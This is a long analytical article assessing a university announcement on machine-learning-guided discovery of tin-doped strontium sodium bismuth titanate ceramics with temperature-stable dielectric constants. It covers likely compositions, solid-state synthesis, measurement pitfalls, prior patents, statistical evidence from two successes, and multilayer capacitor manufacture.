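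Such a filter can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. *Rational Design of Single-Phase High-Entropy Oxides via Large Language Model Data Mining* reports 97.9% accuracy in separating perovskites from other structures among oxides that contain many metals. Suppose a tenth of 150 million compositions would form a perovskite, and a filter correctly classifies 98% of those that would and 98% of those that wouldn't. It would pass 14.7 million perovskites and 2.7 million other compositions, cutting the share of non-perovskites from 90% to 16%. The accuracy would probably be lower on virtual compositions, because many of them differ from anything in the published data.

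These classifiers need examples of both successes and failures, but few failures are published. Desai, Ahn and colleagues (2025) address this in *Bridging the Synthesizability Gap in Perovskites* with positive-unlabeled learning. They had 239 compounds that someone had made and 832 whose status was unknown. Their method trains a classifier on the known successes and an equal number of randomly drawn unlabeled compounds, which it temporarily treats as failures. The classifier then scores the remaining unlabeled compounds. After many repetitions with different draws, each unlabeled compound's average score shows how closely it resembles those that people have made.

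Desai and colleagues include calculated energies among the inputs but don't rely on them alone, because standard calculations assume absolute zero and omit the stabilizing effect of disorder. For an equal mixture of two ions on one site, random mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. That is about 0.018 electronvolts at 25°C and 0.085 at a firing temperature of 1,150°C, enough to favour a mixed perovskite that looks slightly unstable in the calculation.

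Their compounds contain halogens, or elements such as sulfur, in place of oxygen, so researchers would have to retrain the method for oxide ceramics. They would also have to set the passing score carefully, because the method treats some untried compounds as failures, and a strict cut-off would reject unusual compositions mainly for being unusual. The filter would probably make little difference for a familiar perovskite with 1 or 2% tin, but it would be more useful for recipes that combine several elements in untried proportions.

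## Making and measuring the two tin-containing ceramics

The university's announcement, *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials*, calls the three ceramics SNBT (no tin), SNBTS1 (1 mol% tin) and SNBTS2 (2 mol% tin) but does not give their formulas.

### The likely compositions

SNBT most likely stands for strontium sodium bismuth titanate, since researchers often shorten sodium bismuth titanate to NBT. The charges also fit this reading, because bismuth (+3) can offset sodium (+1) to keep the average charge on the A sites at +2, whereas barium (+2) could not. The final S and the digit presumably refer to tin (Sn).

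If tin replaces titanium and the percentages refer to B sites, all three ceramics fit one formula:

Srₓ(Na₀.₅Bi₀.₅)₁₋ₓTi₁₋ᵧSnᵧO₃,

where y is 0, 0.01 or 0.02. The strontium share, x, remains unknown, and related ceramics have very different proportions. In (Ba₀.₂₄Sr₀.₂₄Bi₀.₂₆Na₀.₂₆)(Ti₀.₈₅Zr₀.₁₅)O₃, which Tsinghua University Press presents as the product of another search guided by machine learning, four elements share the A sites almost equally. *Improving the Energy Storage Performance* (2024) describes a relaxor that is about two-thirds sodium bismuth titanate, mixed with barium titanate and a strontium bismuth titanate. It returned 1.02 joules per cubic centimetre from a field of 8.9 volts per micrometre. A dielectric whose constant did not vary with the field would need a value of about 2,900 to do the same, so this family can combine relaxor behaviour with a high constant.

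Other groups also make substitutions as small as the Seoul group's one or two per cent of tin. In the tungsten bronze ceramic that Osama describes, Ba₄(Nd₀.₅Bi₀.₅)₉.₃₃(Ti₀.₉₉Ge₀.₀₁)₁₈O₅₄, germanium occupies 1% of the titanium sites. Bismuth also occupies half of the neodymium sites, so one cannot tell from the finished ceramic how much the germanium contributed. The Seoul group can isolate the effect of tin by comparing its two tin-containing ceramics with its tin-free sample, provided the three are otherwise the same.

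### From powders to a ceramic disc

The announcement does not say how the group made its samples or at what temperatures. Laboratories usually make ceramics like these by the solid-state route, in which powdered oxides and carbonates react in a furnace without melting. As an example, take Na₀.₄Bi₀.₄Sr₀.₂Ti₀.₉₉Sn₀.₀₁O₃, the imagined mixture from the section on data collection with 1% of its titanium replaced by tin. A tenth of a mole requires the following powders:

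| Powder | Weight (g) |
|---|---|
| Sodium carbonate, Na₂CO₃ | 2.120 |
| Bismuth oxide, Bi₂O₃ | 9.319 |
| Strontium carbonate, SrCO₃ | 2.953 |
| Titanium dioxide, TiO₂ | 7.907 |
| Tin dioxide, SnO₂ | 0.151 |

The tin dioxide is less than 1% of the batch. Weighing out 10 milligrams too much would raise the tin content from 1% to 1.07%, which is tolerable. Damp sodium carbonate is a bigger risk. The powder absorbs water from the air, and if 5% of its weight were water, the ceramic would contain 0.38 sodium ions per formula unit instead of 0.40, so researchers dry it before weighing.

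They then grind the powders together in ethanol, usually for many hours, in a rotating jar of hard zirconia balls. The balls wear slightly, which leaves some zirconia in the powder. If 25 milligrams ended up in this batch, zirconium would occupy about 0.2% of the B sites, a fifth as many as tin.

The next step is calcination, typically for a few hours at around 850°C. The carbonates give off carbon dioxide, and the oxides combine into a perovskite. This batch should lose 1.76 grams, or 7.8% of its weight. A smaller loss would mean some carbonate had not reacted, while a larger one could mean the powders were damp or some sodium or bismuth had evaporated.

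The researchers grind the powder again, add a little organic binder and press it into discs. Slow heating to about 600°C burns off the binder. They then sinter the discs, often at 1,100 to 1,200°C for a couple of hours. Atoms diffuse between the grains, which join together as the gaps close. A disc that starts at 60% of its full density and reaches 96% shrinks by about 15% in diameter. Many laboratories bury the discs in powder of the same composition inside a closed crucible. This powder also gives off sodium and bismuth vapour, which slows the loss of those elements from the discs.

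Finally, they grind the two faces flat, coat them with silver paste, and heat the ceramic again to turn the paste into metal electrodes. This makes a capacitor with a single thick layer.

### Checking the crystal structure

X-ray diffraction can show whether the powders formed a single perovskite. Planes of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly at an angle θ where

λ = 2d sin θ.

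Each crystal structure produces its own set of diffraction peaks, so an unexpected peak indicates a second compound. In *Enhanced energy storage properties*, Lim, Pattipaka and colleagues used diffraction to follow structural changes as they added strontium, zinc and niobium to a related material.

Diffraction reveals less when the ceramic contains only 1% tin. If half the tin dioxide in the example failed to react, the unreacted half would make up only 0.36% of the ceramic's weight, and laboratory instruments often miss compounds below 1 or 2%. An electron microscope that maps the elements could find the leftover grains.

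The peaks also move when the crystal expands. A tin ion's radius is 0.0085 nanometres larger than a titanium ion's, and the edge of the cubic cell is twice the distance from a B ion to a neighbouring oxygen. Replacing 1% of the titanium should therefore lengthen the edge by 2 × 0.0085 × 0.01 = 0.00017 nanometres, or about 0.04%. With X-rays from a copper source, a peak at 46.5° on the instrument's 2θ scale would shift down by only about 0.02°. In a typical diffractometer, a sample that sits 0.05 mm too low causes the same shift. To measure the expansion reliably, researchers can mix in a reference powder with known peaks, or fit many peaks at once.

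### The measured curves

To measure a disc, an instrument applies a small alternating voltage and records the capacitance and loss tangent while a chamber slowly changes the temperature. The dielectric constant follows from the capacitance C and the disc's dimensions:

εr = C d / (ε₀ A).

A disc 10 mm across and 1 mm thick, with a dielectric constant of 3,000, has a capacitance of about 2.1 nanofarads. An error of 1% in the diameter changes the calculated constant by 2%. If the thickness is also uncertain by 2%, the combined uncertainty is nearly 3%, so a 3% difference between two ceramics at room temperature may only be measurement error. These errors barely affect the percentage change with temperature, because it is measured on a single disc.

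The announcement shows the measurements of SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 only as curves. The accompanying text gives no dielectric constant at 25°C, percentage change, loss tangent or measuring frequency, and it does not state that either ceramic meets X5R, X6R or X7R.

Whether a dielectric constant counts as high depends on the comparison. *Interpretable machine learning-assisted discovery of BaTiO3-based ceramics with enhanced dielectric constant* reports a barium titanate ceramic with a constant above 7,050 at room temperature and a loss tangent below 0.01. That constant was 32% above the best value in the search's starting data and took only one round of experiments to reach. But the search optimized the constant at room temperature. To meet X7R, a material with such a high value would have to stay above about 6,000 from -55 to 125°C. The Seoul ceramics could be more useful in hot equipment even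 with half the constant.

The group also plotted its two ceramics against barium titanate, which is easy to beat on temperature stability. The dielectric constant of a coarse-grained, undoped barium titanate ceramic typically rises from below 2,000 at 25°C to around 10,000 at its peak. The materials in X7R capacitors are modified to suppress that peak, so they would be a harder test.

SNBT is a better comparison for judging the effect of the tin. The group marked all three ceramics with stars on its chart of dielectric constant against stability, but the announcement does not say how far apart they are. If SNBT is almost as good as the two ceramics with tin on both measures, most of the good performance comes from the strontium, sodium, bismuth and titanium, and the tin adds only a little.

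### Predicted against measured

The group drew the model's predictions as dashed lines over the measurements, and the announcement reports that they "closely reproduced the trends observed experimentally". It gives no error in per cent. A matching trend is what a search for stable materials needs most, and a single average error can be misleading. Here is an invented example:

| | -55°C | 25°C | 85°C | 125°C | Change from 25 to 125°C | Average error |
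|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2,900 | 3,200 | 3,100 | 2,850 | -11% | |
| Model A | 3,190 | 3,520 | 3,410 | 3,135 | -11% | 10% |
| Model B | 2,950 | 3,200 | 3,000 | 2,650 | -17% | 3% |

Model B's predictions are closer to the measurements on average, but they would wrongly rule out a ceramic that meets X7R at all four temperatures. Model A classifies the material correctly, even though it overestimates every value by 10%.

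The error should also be compared with a baseline. Without a model, one could use the measured curve of SNBT as the prediction for both tin-containing ceramics. Because the compositions are so similar, that guess might be accurate to within a few per cent. Close agreement between the dashed and solid lines would then show that the model works for this family of ceramics, but not that it has learned the effect of tin. The predicted differences between SNBT, SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 would also have to match the measured ones to show that. A model may give almost the same prediction for 1% and 2% tin if few of its training examples contain tin (see the section on training).

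### How faults would show

Pores are the least troublesome fault. For roughly spherical pores that fill a fraction p of the ceramic, the measured dielectric constant is approximately

εr = εs × 2(1 − p) / (2 + p),

where εs is the constant of the solid material. With 4% pores the measured value is 6% too low, and with 10% it is 14% too low. The loss is nearly the same at every temperature, so porosity hardly changes the shape of the curve. Researchers can find the pore content by weighing the disc in air and in water to get its density, then comparing this with the density of a perfect crystal. For the example composition, with a cell 0.39 nanometres wide, that is about 5.8 grams per cubic centimetre.

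A second compound can do much more damage, depending on where it sits. Suppose that 1% of a ceramic consists of a compound with a dielectric constant of 50, while the rest has a constant of 3,000. If the compound forms isolated specks, the overall value drops by about 1.5%. If it forms a continuous layer between the grains, the field has to cross it, and the contributions add like capacitors in series:

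1/εr = 0.99/3,000 + 0.01/50,

which gives an overall constant of only about 1,890.

Such layers also flatten the temperature curve. If the grains' dielectric constant falls by 20%, to 2,400, the ceramic's falls by 13.5%, to about 1,630. The ceramic would therefore meet the 15% limit even though the grains alone would not. A flat curve might be useful to a manufacturer whatever its cause, but this one would depend on how the layers formed, and a model that predicts from composition could not account for them.

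Bismuth evaporates with oxygen as Bi₂O₃, so every two bismuth ions lost leave three empty oxygen sites in the crystal. In the example composition, losing 2% of the bismuth would empty 0.4% of the oxygen sites and reduce the disc's weight by 0.9%. Losing 2% of the sodium would empty a third as many sites. Weighing the discs once the binder is gone, and again after sintering, is a simple way to catch a large loss. Many laboratories add a little extra sodium or bismuth at the start, but too much can leave a second compound behind.

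Neighbouring oxygen ions can hop into the empty sites, so the ceramic conducts when it is hot. This adds to the loss tangent by

tan δ = σ / (2πf ε₀ εr),

where σ is the conductivity and f is the frequency. At a conductivity of 10⁻⁵ siemens per metre and a dielectric constant of 3,000, the extra loss is 0.06 at 1,000 cycles per second but only 0.0006 at 100,000. A low loss at one high frequency therefore does not rule out conduction.

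Conduction can make the dielectric constant appear much larger than it is. In an extreme case, the grains conduct freely and only their boundaries, which make up 1% of the thickness, still insulate. All the voltage then falls across the boundaries, so the ceramic behaves like a capacitor a hundredth as thick. If the boundaries have a dielectric constant of 3,000, the ceramic appears to have one of 300,000. An error that large would be obvious, but an inflation of 10% at 125°C would be much harder to notice, and it could make a real drop of 20% look like 12%.

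Measurements at several frequencies can distinguish this from relaxor behaviour. A relaxor's curves for different frequencies separate around and below the peak temperature, then merge above it. If they separate again on further heating, with the highest dielectric constant and a rapidly rising loss at the lowest frequency, mobile charges are probably responsible.

### What tin might do

Tin might have an effect because its larger ions expand the crystal and give the surrounding ions more room to move. But replacing 1% of the titanium with tin stretches the crystal only about as much as warming it by 40 degrees, since ceramics like these lengthen by roughly 0.001% per degree.

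Barium titanate gives us reason to doubt that expansion is the main cause. Squeezing it lowers the Curie temperature, so stretching it should raise the Curie temperature, but tin lowers the Curie temperature even though it stretches the crystal. Some other property of tin must outweigh its size, most likely its full d shell, which makes it much less prone than titanium to move off centre. A tin ion therefore disrupts the coordinated shifts of neighbouring titanium ions that produce a shared polarization.

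Another explanation is that tin makes the surroundings of the ions more varied and breaks the polarization into smaller regions. Even 1% tin is enough to affect many of these regions. A sphere 4 nanometres across contains about 560 unit cells, so on average it would hold five or six tin ions at 1% and about 11 at 2%. But the A sites are already very disordered if they contain a random mixture of sodium, bismuth and strontium. Tin also has the same +4 charge as titanium, so it disturbs the local electric fields only indirectly, by pushing on its neighbours and by not shifting with them. The zinc (+2) and niobium (+5) in Lim and colleagues' additive disturb those fields more directly. Tin may well make the peak a little broader, but 1% is unlikely to turn an ordinary ferroelectric into a relaxor.

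A steady shift in the X-ray peaks as tin increases from 0 to 1 to 2% would support the expansion. A rise in the exponent γ of the modified Curie–Weiss law, or electron microscope images of smaller polar regions, would support the greater variety. The announcement shows only electrical measurements, and either explanation could produce a flatter curve.

Both explanations assume that tin simply takes the place of titanium. *Effects of Sn4+ solid solubility mechanisms on the electromechanical and energy storage performance* (Zaman, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in (Ba₀.₈₅Ca₀.₁₅)(Ti₀.₉₂₋ₓSnₓZr₀.₀₈)O₃, with x from 0 to 0.10. It reports that the way tin dissolves in the crystal is complex and depends on the tin content. The site tin occupies matters because the crystal has to balance any surplus charge. A +4 tin ion on a B site replaces an ion of equal charge and needs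 no compensation, but on an A site, where the average charge is +2, it brings two surplus charges that an empty A site could offset. Such defects can alter the polarization and the conductivity. The ceramic in this study contains neither sodium nor bismuth, so the details may not apply to SNBT, where evaporation creates further defects.

Tin could also affect the dielectric constant through the microstructure. Small additions often change how fast grains grow during sintering, and grain size strongly affects the dielectric constant of barium titanate. If each ceramic came from a single batch, an accidental difference in density or bismuth content could look like an effect of tin. Making several batches at each tin content would show how much batches vary by chance.

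A zirconium version would help to separate the effect of tin's size from that of its chemistry. Zirconium also has a charge of +4, and its radius is 0.072 nanometres, so replacing 0.74% of the titanium with zirconium should expand the crystal as much as 1% tin does. The expansion would be a plausible cause if the two ceramics had the same curve, but if only the tin version were flatter, the difference between the d shells of tin and zirconium would be a better explanation.

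## Judging what the search contributed

Even if SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 are excellent ceramics, they may not be new, and finding them may not have required machine learning. Their quality depends on how they compare with the best competing materials, their novelty on whether earlier papers or patents describe them, and the model's value on how well other ways of choosing samples would have done.

### How the ceramics compare with the best alternatives

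The Seoul group plotted its ceramics against undoped barium titanate, which is easy to beat. Commercial X7R ceramics, which typically have dielectric constants between 2,000 and 4,000 at 25°C, are a harder test.

Other competing materials have lower constants but work over a much wider temperature range. One is the strontium sodium niobate that Brown and colleagues modified with calcium, yttrium and zirconium. They also cite an earlier ceramic from their own laboratory, a mixture of sodium bismuth titanate, sodium niobate and a barium calcium titanate containing zirconium. Its constant stays within 15% of 1,300 from -55 to 300°C.

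The competing material closest in chemistry to the Seoul ceramics already contains tin. In *Dielectric temperature stability and energy storage performance of B-site Sn4+-doped BNKBST ceramics*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied the tin content of a titanate with bismuth, sodium, potassium and strontium on its A sites. Their best version had a dielectric constant that changed by less than 15% between 30 and 400°C. At a field of 8 volts per micrometre, it returned 0.81 joules per cubic centimetre with an efficiency of 89.5%. That energy corresponds to a dielectric constant of about 2,900, by the same rough estimate used for the 2024 relaxor in the previous section.

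| Material | Dielectric constant | Temperature range | Variation within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoped barium titanate | Below 2,000 at 25°C, about 10,000 at its peak | No wide stable range | Several-fold |
| Commercial X7R ceramics | Typically 2,000 to 4,000 | -55 to 125°C | ±15% of the 25°C value |
| Niobate, lightly modified | 1,565 | -65 to 325°C | ±15% of the middle value |
| Niobate, more heavily modified | 1,310 | -65 to 300°C | ±10% of the middle value |
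| Sodium bismuth titanate mixture | 1,300 | -55 to 300°C | ±15% |
| Tin-containing ceramic from 2020 | Roughly 2,900, estimated from stored energy | 30 to 400°C | Less than 15% from the 150°C value |
| SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 | "High", no figure in the announcement | "Broad", no limits in the announcement | No figure in the announcement |

The percentages in the last column have different reference points. The lightly modified niobate reaches its middle value of 1,565 at about 105°C, not 25°C, and its dielectric constant can lie anywhere between 1,330 and 1,800. If the constant were 1,700 at 25°C, a low of 1,330 would be 22% below that, outside the 15% limit. The more heavily modified version has its middle value at 25°C, so it meets the limit comfortably.

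Dong and colleagues' choice of 150°C as the reference temperature matters in a similar way. A ceramic whose dielectric constant is 14% lower at 30°C than at 150°C would meet their criterion, but measured from 30°C, its constant rises 16% on heating to 150°C. Their stable range also starts at 30°C, so it is not evidence of good performance at lower temperatures, such as on a winter night.

The table has no ceramic with a dielectric constant above 2,000 that stays within 15% from -55°C to 200°C or more. Barium titanate parts rated to 175°C already exist, and the niobates would need more or thinner layers to match that capacitance. SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 would be a real advance if they filled this gap. If their stable range ends at 125°C, they would do roughly what X7R ceramics already do and would need a clearly higher constant to justify a new process.

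The niobates may also have room to improve, because Brown and colleagues' samples reached only 92 to 93% of full density. By the porosity formula from the previous section, the ceramic with a dielectric constant of 1,565 would reach about 1,750 if it were fully dense.

The Seoul group's other chart compares its ceramics with lead-free dielectrics from earlier papers, which is a more demanding test than comparing them with barium titanate. But the caption in *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* does not define the measure of stability. If the chart uses the total variation over whatever range each paper covered, it would favour materials that nobody had tested at extreme temperatures. A ceramic that varies by 10% between 25 and 150°C would appear more stable than a niobate that varies by 15% over a 390-degree range. A fair chart would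 use the same temperature range and reference temperature for every material, and leave out materials without enough data.

### What earlier researchers had already made

In April 2025 the European Patent Office granted a patent on capacitor ceramics made of bismuth, sodium, strontium and titanium, the same elements that SNBT probably contains. *Bismuth Sodium Strontium Titanate-Based Dielectric Composition, Dielectric Element, Electronic Component* (Imura and Terada, 2025) describes parts for high voltages and temperatures. TDK Electronics, a German subsidiary of the Japanese component maker TDK, owns the patent, and the first application dates from May 2015.

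The main claim covers perovskites that contain those four elements plus a rare earth, such as lanthanum, and have an average grain size of 0.1 to 1 µm. Further claims add small amounts of lithium or potassium, and of copper, manganese, zinc, magnesium or cobalt. None of these claims lists tin. If SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 contain only the elements their names suggest, they have no rare earth and fall outside the main claim.

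The patent's comparison samples are more useful for judging whether a ceramic is new than the claims, which concern who may sell it. Imura and Terada made three ceramics without a rare earth to show what their invention improved on. One had 0.40 bismuth, 0.39 sodium and 0.21 strontium ions for each titanium ion. So an industrial laboratory was already using a plain bismuth sodium strontium titanate as a baseline in the middle of the last decade. The patent also cites work on closely related mixtures from 2005 and 2012.

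That baseline did poorly in TDK's tests. Imura and Terada measured the dielectric constant at 25°C under a steady field of 8 volts per micrometre, and the electrical resistivity at 150°C. To pass, a ceramic needed a constant of at least 800 and a resistivity of at least 10¹² ohm-centimetres. The three plain ceramics had constants of 600 to 780 and resistivities of 1 to 8 × 10¹¹, so all three failed both tests. A ceramic with almost the same composition and grain size as the one above, but with 1% lanthanum, had a constant of 1,010 and a resistivity of 2 × 10¹².

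These constants can't be compared with ones measured without a steady field, which are usually much higher, but they are a reason to check the Seoul ceramics for weakness under a steady field. If tin does not help as lanthanum does, a manufacturer might want to add lanthanum too, and the resulting material could fall under the main claim of TDK's European patent. That patent will expire in May 2036 at the latest, 20 years after filing.

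Dong and colleagues' ceramic overlaps with the Seoul work in a different way, because it includes tin. They describe it as a mixture of two compounds, 65% Bi₀.₅Na₀.₂₅K₀.₂₅TiO₃ and 35% Bi₀.₂Sr₀.₇Ti₁₋ₓSnₓO₃, and x was 0.02 in the version with the best temperature stability. Only the second compound contains tin, so tin occupies 0.35 × 2% = 0.7% of all the B sites, close to the 1% in SNBTS1. The same calculation for the A sites gives 0.395 bismuth, 0.1625 each of sodium and potassium, and 0.245 strontium per formula unit. The total is 0.965, so 3.5% of the A sites are empty by design.

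| | TDK patent | 2020 tin study | SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 (probable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sites | Bismuth, sodium, strontium, a rare earth | Bismuth, sodium, potassium, strontium, 3.5% empty | Bismuth, sodium, strontium |
| B sites | Titanium | Titanium, 0.7% tin | Titanium, 1 or 2% tin |
| Main electrical tests | Constant under a steady field at 25°C, resistivity at 150°C | Constant from 30 to 400°C, stored energy | Constant and loss over a broad temperature range |

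Neither document describes a bismuth sodium strontium titanate with tin and without potassium, so the exact compositions may well be new. But the host material was already known, and others had already thought of adding about 1% tin to a closely related material to get a flat temperature curve. Other groups were also searching similar materials. One team, whose related ceramic is presented by Tsinghua University Press, combined machine learning with domain knowledge to improve energy storage and reached 10.8 joules per cubic centimetre at 86% efficiency.

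A small change in composition can still have a surprising effect. Brown and colleagues flattened their niobate's curve by replacing about 1% of its strontium with yttrium, along with similarly small amounts of calcium and zirconium. They point out that perovskites usually need much more mixing than this to broaden the peak noticeably. If 1% tin had a large effect in SNBT, that would be a more interesting discovery than the formula. The distance between SNBT and SNBTS1 on the group's chart therefore matters for novelty as well as quality.

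### What two successes can show

The group made two of the 37 candidates and reports that both worked. Suppose that a fraction p of the candidates on the shortlist would succeed, and that the two results are independent. The chance of two successes is then p². Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = √0.05 = 0.22.

If the true success rate were below 22%, two successes out of two would happen less than 5% of the time, so 22% is the one-sided 95% lower bound. The data are therefore consistent with a model that is right almost every time or only a quarter of the time.

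The two results are not independent. SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 have the same host and differ only by one percentage point of tin, so if one of them has a flat curve, the other probably does too. With a correlation ρ between the outcomes, the chance of two successes becomes

p² + ρ p(1 − p).

The lower bound falls to 9% at ρ = 0.5 and to 6% at ρ = 0.8. If one result completely determined the other, the group would in effect have run a single trial, and the bound would be 5%.

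This calculation also assumes that the two were drawn at random from the shortlist. The group may have picked the ones with the best predictions, or the easiest to make. That is a sensible way to get a good ceramic, but the result would then be weak evidence about the other 35. Making ten candidates from different parts of the list would be far more informative, because ten successes would put the bound at 74%.

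A success rate also depends on how success is defined. The announcement gives no thresholds, and a lenient definition makes almost any method look good. In an extreme example, the TDK patent lists 102 ceramics with a rare earth and grains of the right size, all of which passed both of its tests. Imura and Terada chose the examples and the limits to support a claim, so the result doesn't estimate how often such recipes work. It does show that a high success rate is possible without machine learning once researchers know which family of materials to search.

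For the same reason, the model's success rate means little unless we know how often an ordinary choice from the same family succeeds. If half of all reasonable recipes were good enough, two picked at random would both succeed a quarter of the time. If only one in ten were good enough, both would succeed only 1% of the time, and much more of the success could be credited to the model.

Two of the patent's ceramics had the right elements but failed because their grains were the wrong size. One, with grains of 1.23 µm, had a resistivity of 7 × 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, while a ceramic with the same composition and grains of 0.95 µm reached 2 × 10¹² and passed. In the other case, increasing the grain size from 0.09 to 0.19 µm raised the dielectric constant under a steady field from 650 to 930. A model given only compositions would make the same prediction for both ceramics in each pair. How well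 a laboratory controls its furnace can therefore make a model's choices look better or worse than they are.

### A test against experts and simple rules

The most direct way to measure the model's contribution would be to make equal numbers of ceramics chosen by the model, by experts and by a simple rule. All three methods should have the same target, permitted elements and 448 papers. The experts must choose before seeing the shortlist. One laboratory should then make all the samples in random order, and the people who fire and measure them should not know which method chose each sample.

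The simple rule could be to take the best lead-free ceramic in the published data and replace 1% or 2% of its titanium with another ion of the same charge. That gives six recipes if the options are tin, zirconium and hafnium. If the starting material were SNBT, two of the six would be SNBTS1 and SNBTS2.

The model's contribution therefore depends on how the group arrived at SNBT. If the model picked this host out of 150 million compositions, it did something the rule cannot do. But if the group already had SNBT in mind and used the model to choose an additive, a few days of ordinary laboratory work might have produced the same result. The announcement calls SNBT a reference material and does not explain how the group arrived at it.

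Another simple rule is to vary one ingredient at a time. The TDK patent contains enough data to show how well that can work. These six ceramics all have 3.3% lanthanum, no other additives and grains of about 0.9 to 1 µm:

| Strontium ions per titanium ion | Dielectric constant at 8 volts per micrometre |
|---|---|
| 0.150 | 1,420 |
| 0.204 | 1,800 |
| 0.306 | 2,000 |
| 0.458 | 1,550 |
| 0.614 | 1,050 |
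| 0.770 | 950 |

The constant peaks at around 0.3, which is clear without a model. No other ceramic in the patent has a higher constant. For comparison, Imura and Terada cite an earlier barium titanate material with a constant of 900 to 950 in a weaker field of 5 volts per micrometre. Machine learning should have a larger advantage when several ingredients interact, because a series like this one would then miss the best combinations. With five ingredients at six levels each, testing every combination would take 6⁵ = 7,776 samples.

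Two samples per group would not be enough to tell the methods apart. If the methods were equally good and exactly two of the four ceramics succeeded, both successes would come from the model's pair one time in six. With ten samples per group, eight successes against two would be convincing, since chance would produce a lead at least that large only about 1% of the time. Seven against four would not be convincing, since chance would produce a lead at least that large 18% of the time.

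A modest advantage would take much more work to detect. If 50% of the model's ceramics passed and 25% of the experts' did, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 58 ceramics per group, by the standard formula. Recording how far each curve departs from its 25°C value, rather than only whether it passes, would reduce that number. For example, if the largest change averaged 12% for the model's ceramics and 18% for the experts', with a standard deviation of 5 points in each group, comparing the averages would take about 11 ceramics per group, while counting passes at the 15% limit would take about 18.

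The group could do some of this testing without making new ceramics. It could retrain its model on papers published before 2020 and see how highly the model ranks the good ceramics that appeared afterwards, including Dong and colleagues'. It could test the simple rule the same way. If the model placed most of the later successes near the top of its list and the rule did not, that would be good evidence that the model can predict discoveries. The test would be imperfect because researchers mainly publish the ceramics that worked, but it would cover dozens of materials instead of two.

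The same comparison could also measure speed, the subject of the announcement's headline. A method with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to find its first good ceramic, which is between four and five attempts at the lower bound of 22%. An expert who succeeds a quarter of the time needs four on average. The Seoul results are therefore consistent with either a large saving of laboratory work or none, before counting the time spent building the dataset.

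### The evidence from two other projects

Unlike the Seoul group, the team behind the tungsten bronze ceramic that Osama describes built compact prototype chip capacitors. A prototype has to withstand steps that a laboratory disc never goes through, so it is stronger evidence that the material is useful. But it adds no evidence that machine learning was necessary, because the same ceramic would make an equally good capacitor if someone had found it by trial and error.

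That team used what Osama calls a hierarchical strategy, in which machine learning first identified tungsten bronze oxides as a promising family and then guided the addition of bismuth and germanium. Manufacturers have used barium neodymium titanates in temperature-stable components for decades, often with bismuth, so an experienced chemist would probably have suggested the family and the bismuth. Germanium is a less obvious choice, so if it improved the ceramic, machine learning would deserve more credit for that choice.

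In the Penn State University project that Dehnel and Lucas describe, researchers screened a language model's suggestions before testing any of them. The energy harvester they built shows that a model and experts together can produce something that works. But the experts may have screened out most of the bad suggestions, in which case the success rate in the laboratory would overstate how good the model's suggestions were.

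The researchers could separate the language model's contribution from their own by making a few extra samples. They could make some of the proposals they had rejected, without telling the people measuring the samples which ones these were, to see whether their own judgement improved the list. They could also make some compositions they had thought of without the language model, to see whether its suggestions were better than theirs. The Seoul group could run a similar test on its 37 candidates by asking ceramicists to rank them and then making several from the top and bottom of the ranking.

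Repeated rounds of synthesis, like the four that Xi and colleagues ran, provide more evidence. If the ceramics improve from round to round by more than the usual scatter between batches, the search is probably learning something. But an expert who saw the same results would also make better choices each round, so a comparison group of human-chosen samples is still needed.

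## Turning the ceramic into a working capacitor

The Seoul group measured its two ceramics as materials, and the university's announcement, *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials*, mentions no layered component. By contrast, the team behind the tungsten bronze ceramic that Osama describes went on to make prototype chip capacitors. The announcement mentions smartphones and electric vehicles only as products that contain multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs), and does not mention power electronics or aerospace. Blizovsky goes a little further, writing that the materials may in future suit ceramic capacitors in electric cars and power electronics. That would require making the ceramic in layers far thinner than a laboratory disc, with metal between them, at a price carmakers will pay.

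### From powder to chip

Manufacture starts with a fine powder. A fired layer 1 µm thick should be several grains deep, so the particles have to be around 0.1 to 0.2 µm across. Ordinary solid-state synthesis followed by ball milling usually gives coarser particles, so a new material would first need a better powder process.

The manufacturer mixes the powder with solvent, a polymer binder and a dispersant to make a slurry. Fine particles tend to clump, and a clump 1 µm wide would span a whole layer. In *Exploration of surface treatment and liquid additive processing*, Cheon, Nam and colleagues compared several silane coupling agents for dispersing barium titanate particles. These molecules attach to the particles' surface. The researchers evaluated the dried sheets and sample chips because a slurry that looks smooth can still produce a poor capacitor.

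A machine then spreads the slurry on a moving plastic film and dries it into a flexible tape. It prints rectangles of metal paste on the tape to form the electrodes. It then stacks hundreds of printed sheets, shifting every second one sideways, presses the stack and cuts it into thousands of chips. Because of the shift, alternate electrodes reach opposite ends of each chip.

Manufacturers heat the stack slowly to burn off the binder, then fire it at a higher temperature to sinter the metal and ceramic together. The metal powder starts to shrink at a much lower temperature than the ceramic, which can tear the electrodes or split the layers, so they usually add ceramic powder to the metal paste to delay the metal's shrinkage. Finally, they coat the two ends with metal, often copper plated with nickel and then tin, to connect the electrodes and allow soldering.

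In *Compositionally Graded Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2017) followed much the same steps on a laboratory scale. They made eight versions of a barium titanate ceramic, with 1 to 8% tin. Each version has a different Curie temperature. They stacked two layers of each in turn until they had 48 layers, printed platinum electrodes, hot-pressed the stack and fired it at 1,300°C for two hours. The ceramic layers were about 40 µm thick and the electrodes about 3 µm, and the layers did not split, even though the eight compositions expand by different amounts when heated.

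A laboratory could make a stack like this from SNBTS1, though Song and colleagues warn that ceramics containing alkali elements, such as sodium, are hard to process.

### Bismuth and nickel electrodes

Most MLCCs have nickel electrodes because nickel is cheap. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *Study on the Electrical propertics of high capacitance Multilayer Ceramic Capacitor*, say that nickel made thinner layers possible at acceptable cost. A capacitor of a given height has more electrodes when its layers are thinner, so the price of the metal matters more.

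Nickel oxidizes when fired in air. According to standard thermodynamic data, it stays metallic at 1,150°C only when the oxygen pressure is below about 5 × 10⁻⁹ atmospheres (in air it is 0.21). Barium titanate tolerates such low oxygen reasonably well. It loses a little oxygen, which would make it conduct, but additives such as manganese limit the damage, and a second heating in slightly more oxygen repairs most of the rest.

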